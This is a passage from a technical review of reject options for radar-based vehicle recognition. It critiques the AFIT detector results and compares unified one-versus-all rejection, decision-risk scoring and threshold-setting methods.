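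When the detectors were tested alone and each was given the correct type to check, those using a self-organising map (a kind of neural network) were right 70 percent of the time, and those using a probabilistic neural network were right 81 percent of the time. The published counts do not support Turnbaugh's description of these results as very favourable. They add up to 360 library inputs and 1,800 unknown ones for each detector, so a detector that always answered "unknown" would be right 83 percent of the time.

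| Detector | Library inputs accepted | Unknown inputs accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-organising map | 15% | 18% | 70% |
| Probabilistic neural network | 9% | 5% | 81% |
| Always "unknown" | 0% | 0% | 83% |

The self-organising map accepted unknown vehicles slightly more often than the vehicles it was trained to recognise. The probabilistic network did a little better than chance, but it rejected 91 percent of library vehicles.

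The results for the combined system look much better. It used the probabilistic network as its detector and merged two radar channels. Each additional look came from one degree further round the vehicle. The last column gives test results at a depression angle of 10 degrees, after training at 6 to 8 degrees.

| Looks | Hostile vehicles labelled hostile | Declaration rate | Unknown types detected | Unknown types detected at 10° |
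|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.5% | 55.8% | 66.1% | 52.8% |
| 2 | 95.9% | 56.0% | 69.8% | 58.9% |
| 5 | 97.2% | 58.8% | 86.2% | 78.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 72.3% | 95.4% | 88.4% |

Detecting 95 percent of unknown types after ten looks would be a strong result if few library vehicles were also called unknown, but the combined tables don't report how many were. Without that number, nobody can tell how much of the detection rate comes from recognising unknown types and how much from calling most vehicles unknown. The reported figures also conflict, because a system cannot label 56 percent of library vehicles if its detector accepts only 9 percent of them. Either the detector behaved differently inside the combined system, or the declaration rate leaves out the library vehicles that the detector rejected, just as the accuracy figures leave out refused vehicles.

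The comparison with earlier work has a similar weakness. Friend's system detected only 46 to 50 percent of unknown types after ten looks, but it labelled 98 to 99 percent of vehicles. Turnbaugh acknowledges the trade-off between declaration rate and accuracy.

Results from Friend's method also show that more looks do not necessarily help both refusals. In a replication reported by Turnbaugh, going from two looks to ten raised accuracy on library types from about 95 to 98 percent but lowered detection of unknown types from about 71 to 60 percent. Leap's explanation is that a vehicle's range profile changes so much over ten degrees that its average distance to its own type grows, while the distance to a wrong type can fall within the accepted limit. A system that averages several looks should therefore check its novelty threshold separately for each number of looks.

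### Where the rejector gets its information

Hendrickx and colleagues sort rejectors by how they connect to the classifier. A separated rejector, like the distance filter described earlier, filters inputs before they reach the classifier. This saves computation and makes clear why the system gave no label. A dependent rejector uses the classifier's output, so it can detect ambiguity, but only as well as the classifier's confidence measure allows. An integrated rejector is part of the classifier, with refusal as an extra output. Training the two together can improve both, but it requires a new training method and makes their effects impossible to tell apart, which is a drawback for a system meant to give reasons.

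Under this definition, the margin rule in the AFIT system is a dependent rejector. The unknown-type detectors are too, because the classifier's label determines which detector examines the input, although Turnbaugh calls them independent of the classifier. If the classifier mistakes a BMP-2 for a T-72, the input goes to the T-72's detector, which has learned to reject BMP-2s. If the detector works, the system reports "unknown" for a vehicle in its library. That is better than a wrong label, but it gives the analyst the wrong reason for the rejection. Running the detector for the second-nearest type before reporting "unknown" would catch some of these cases.

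### One network with both refusals

A one-versus-all network can be an integrated rejector that still keeps the two refusals apart. Cheng, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Unified Classification and Rejection*, start from a yes-or-no output for each type. They combine the outputs by considering only the cases in which exactly one type says yes or none does, and rescaling the probabilities of these cases to add up to one. If a and b are the raw scores for the T-72 and the BMP-2, the result is

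p(T-72) = e^a / (1 + e^a + e^b)  and  p(unknown) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

This is softmax with an extra type whose raw score is always 0. The decision rule has the same precedence as the AFIT system:

1. If "unknown" has the highest probability, reject the input as novel.
2. Otherwise, if the highest probability is at or below a threshold, reject it as ambiguous.
3. Otherwise, name the type.

The table uses raw scores from earlier examples, an invented pair for the unseen T-72, and a threshold of 0.9.

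| Object | Raw scores (T-72, BMP-2) | p(T-72) | p(BMP-2) | p(unknown) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear T-72 | 5, 2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 | T-72 |
| Poor image of a BMP-2 | 2.1, 2.4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | ambiguous |
| Unseen version of the T-72 | 0.5, −1 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.33 | ambiguous |
| Civilian tractor | −1, −3 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.71 | unknown |

The system calls both the poor BMP-2 image and the unseen T-72 ambiguous, but for different reasons. The BMP-2 image lies between two library types, while the two leading outputs for the unseen T-72 are "T-72" and "unknown". A short list of "T-72 or BMP-2" would be misleading for the unseen T-72, so a designer should build the list from all the outputs, including "unknown".

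The first step has no threshold to adjust, because "unknown" has the highest probability exactly when no raw score is above 0. In Cheng and colleagues' version, the network learns a prototype and a distance limit for each type, and a type's raw score is 0 when the squared distance to its prototype equals its limit. The limit therefore acts as a novelty threshold. Training sets it using library types alone, so it depends on where the network places BMP-2s but not on where it places bulldozers.

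Cheng and colleagues tested the network on photographs, with house numbers, textures and scenes as the unknown images. With CIFAR-10 as the library, its AUROC was 94.7 percent, against 91.6 for ordinary softmax and 94.4 for a nearest-neighbour distance. With CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 81.5 percent, against 76.6 for softmax, but the best score for an ordinary network was 83.0. It was at least as accurate as the ordinary networks on the library types. These unknown images differ far more from the library than an unseen tank would from a target library, so the experiment provides little evidence about near-known unknowns.

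### Scoring the risk of a decision

Another approach leaves the decision alone and estimates how likely it is to be wrong, so that a person can review the riskiest ones. Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev (2025), in *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition*, do this for systems that either name a known class or reject the input as unknown. Their score has four parts, three of which are probabilities of an error:

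- False acceptance, if the system named a type: the probability that the object is unknown.
- Misidentification, if the system named a type: the probability that the object is some other library type.
- False rejection, if the system rejected the object: the probability that it belongs to the library after all.
- A penalty for an unspecific rejection, which is not the probability of any error.

If the system named the poor BMP-2 image in the table a BMP-2, the risk of misidentification would be 0.40 and the risk of false acceptance 0.05. If it named the unseen T-72 a T-72, the risks would be 0.12 and 0.33, respectively. A designer could have the system report the reason that matches the larger risk, which would be "T-72 or BMP-2" for the first vehicle and "T-72 or unknown" for the second.

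The penalty deals with poor images that the system mistakes for new types. A badly blurred T-72 may lie so far from the library that its probability of being unknown is 0.98. The risk of false rejection is then only 0.02, although the rejection is wrong. Erlygin and colleagues treat the unknown types as a continuous range of possible identities instead of one class, which is the "mixed prior" of the title. They can then measure whether an image points to a particular unknown identity or to none, on a scale from near 0 for a sharp image to 1 for one that carries no information. A sharp image of a tractor with the same probability of being unknown might score 0.1, for a penalty of 0.98 × 0.1, or about 0.10. The blurred T-72 might score 0.9, for a penalty of 0.88, and the system can send it for another look instead of a search outside the library.

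The final score is a weighted sum of the four parts, and its performance depends heavily on the weights. In a test on faces, Erlygin and colleagues measured how well the score ranked wrong decisions ahead of right ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The result was 0.44 with equal weights and 0.83 with tuned weights. The penalty made little difference on faces, but on voices it raised the result from 0.82 to 0.89 in one setting. Tuning requires labelled examples of every kind of error, including unknown identities that the system accepted. The tests used faces, whales, voices and text, so it is unclear how the score would work on radar images.

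### Setting the two thresholds

The ambiguity threshold protects against wrong labels on library vehicles, so a developer can choose it from the risk-coverage curve described earlier. This requires no examples of unknown types, provided the library images represent field conditions.

The novelty threshold affects both the share of library vehicles refused and the share of unknown vehicles accepted, but library images are enough to measure only the first. Turnbaugh describes how this problem recurred in earlier AFIT work. Friend set each type's limit at the largest distance among its correctly identified training images. Friend also considered using the median distance plus a multiple of the typical deviation, but did not pursue it because choosing the multiple required unknown examples. Turnbaugh points out that using the largest distance has the same problem, since somebody has to choose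 which quantile of the distances to use.

Turnbaugh's simple rule sets the limit at the mean distance plus α standard deviations. In this example, T-72 distances average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The last two columns show the results for two hypothetical unknown types with the same standard deviation.

| α | Limit | T-72s refused | Unknowns accepted if they average 3.5 | Unknowns accepted if they average 2.5 |
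|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 16% | 2% | 50% |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2% | 16% | 84% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.1% | 50% | 98% |

The T-72 images are the same whichever unknown type appears in the field, so a developer cannot tell from them which of the last two columns applies. With only library data, the developer can choose how many T-72s to reject but must accept whatever detection rate results. Tests with held-out types or known negatives can only roughly estimate that rate.

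It makes sense to set the novelty threshold first and then tune the ambiguity threshold on the library vehicles that pass it. If a developer sets each threshold separately to refuse 10 percent of library vehicles, the system may refuse 10 to 20 percent in total, depending on how many vehicles fail both tests.

Once the system is in the field, analysts will eventually find real unknown vehicles among those it rejected. These are a biased sample for resetting the threshold, because they leave out every unknown vehicle that the system accepted. To find those, analysts also have to check a random sample of the vehicles it accepted.
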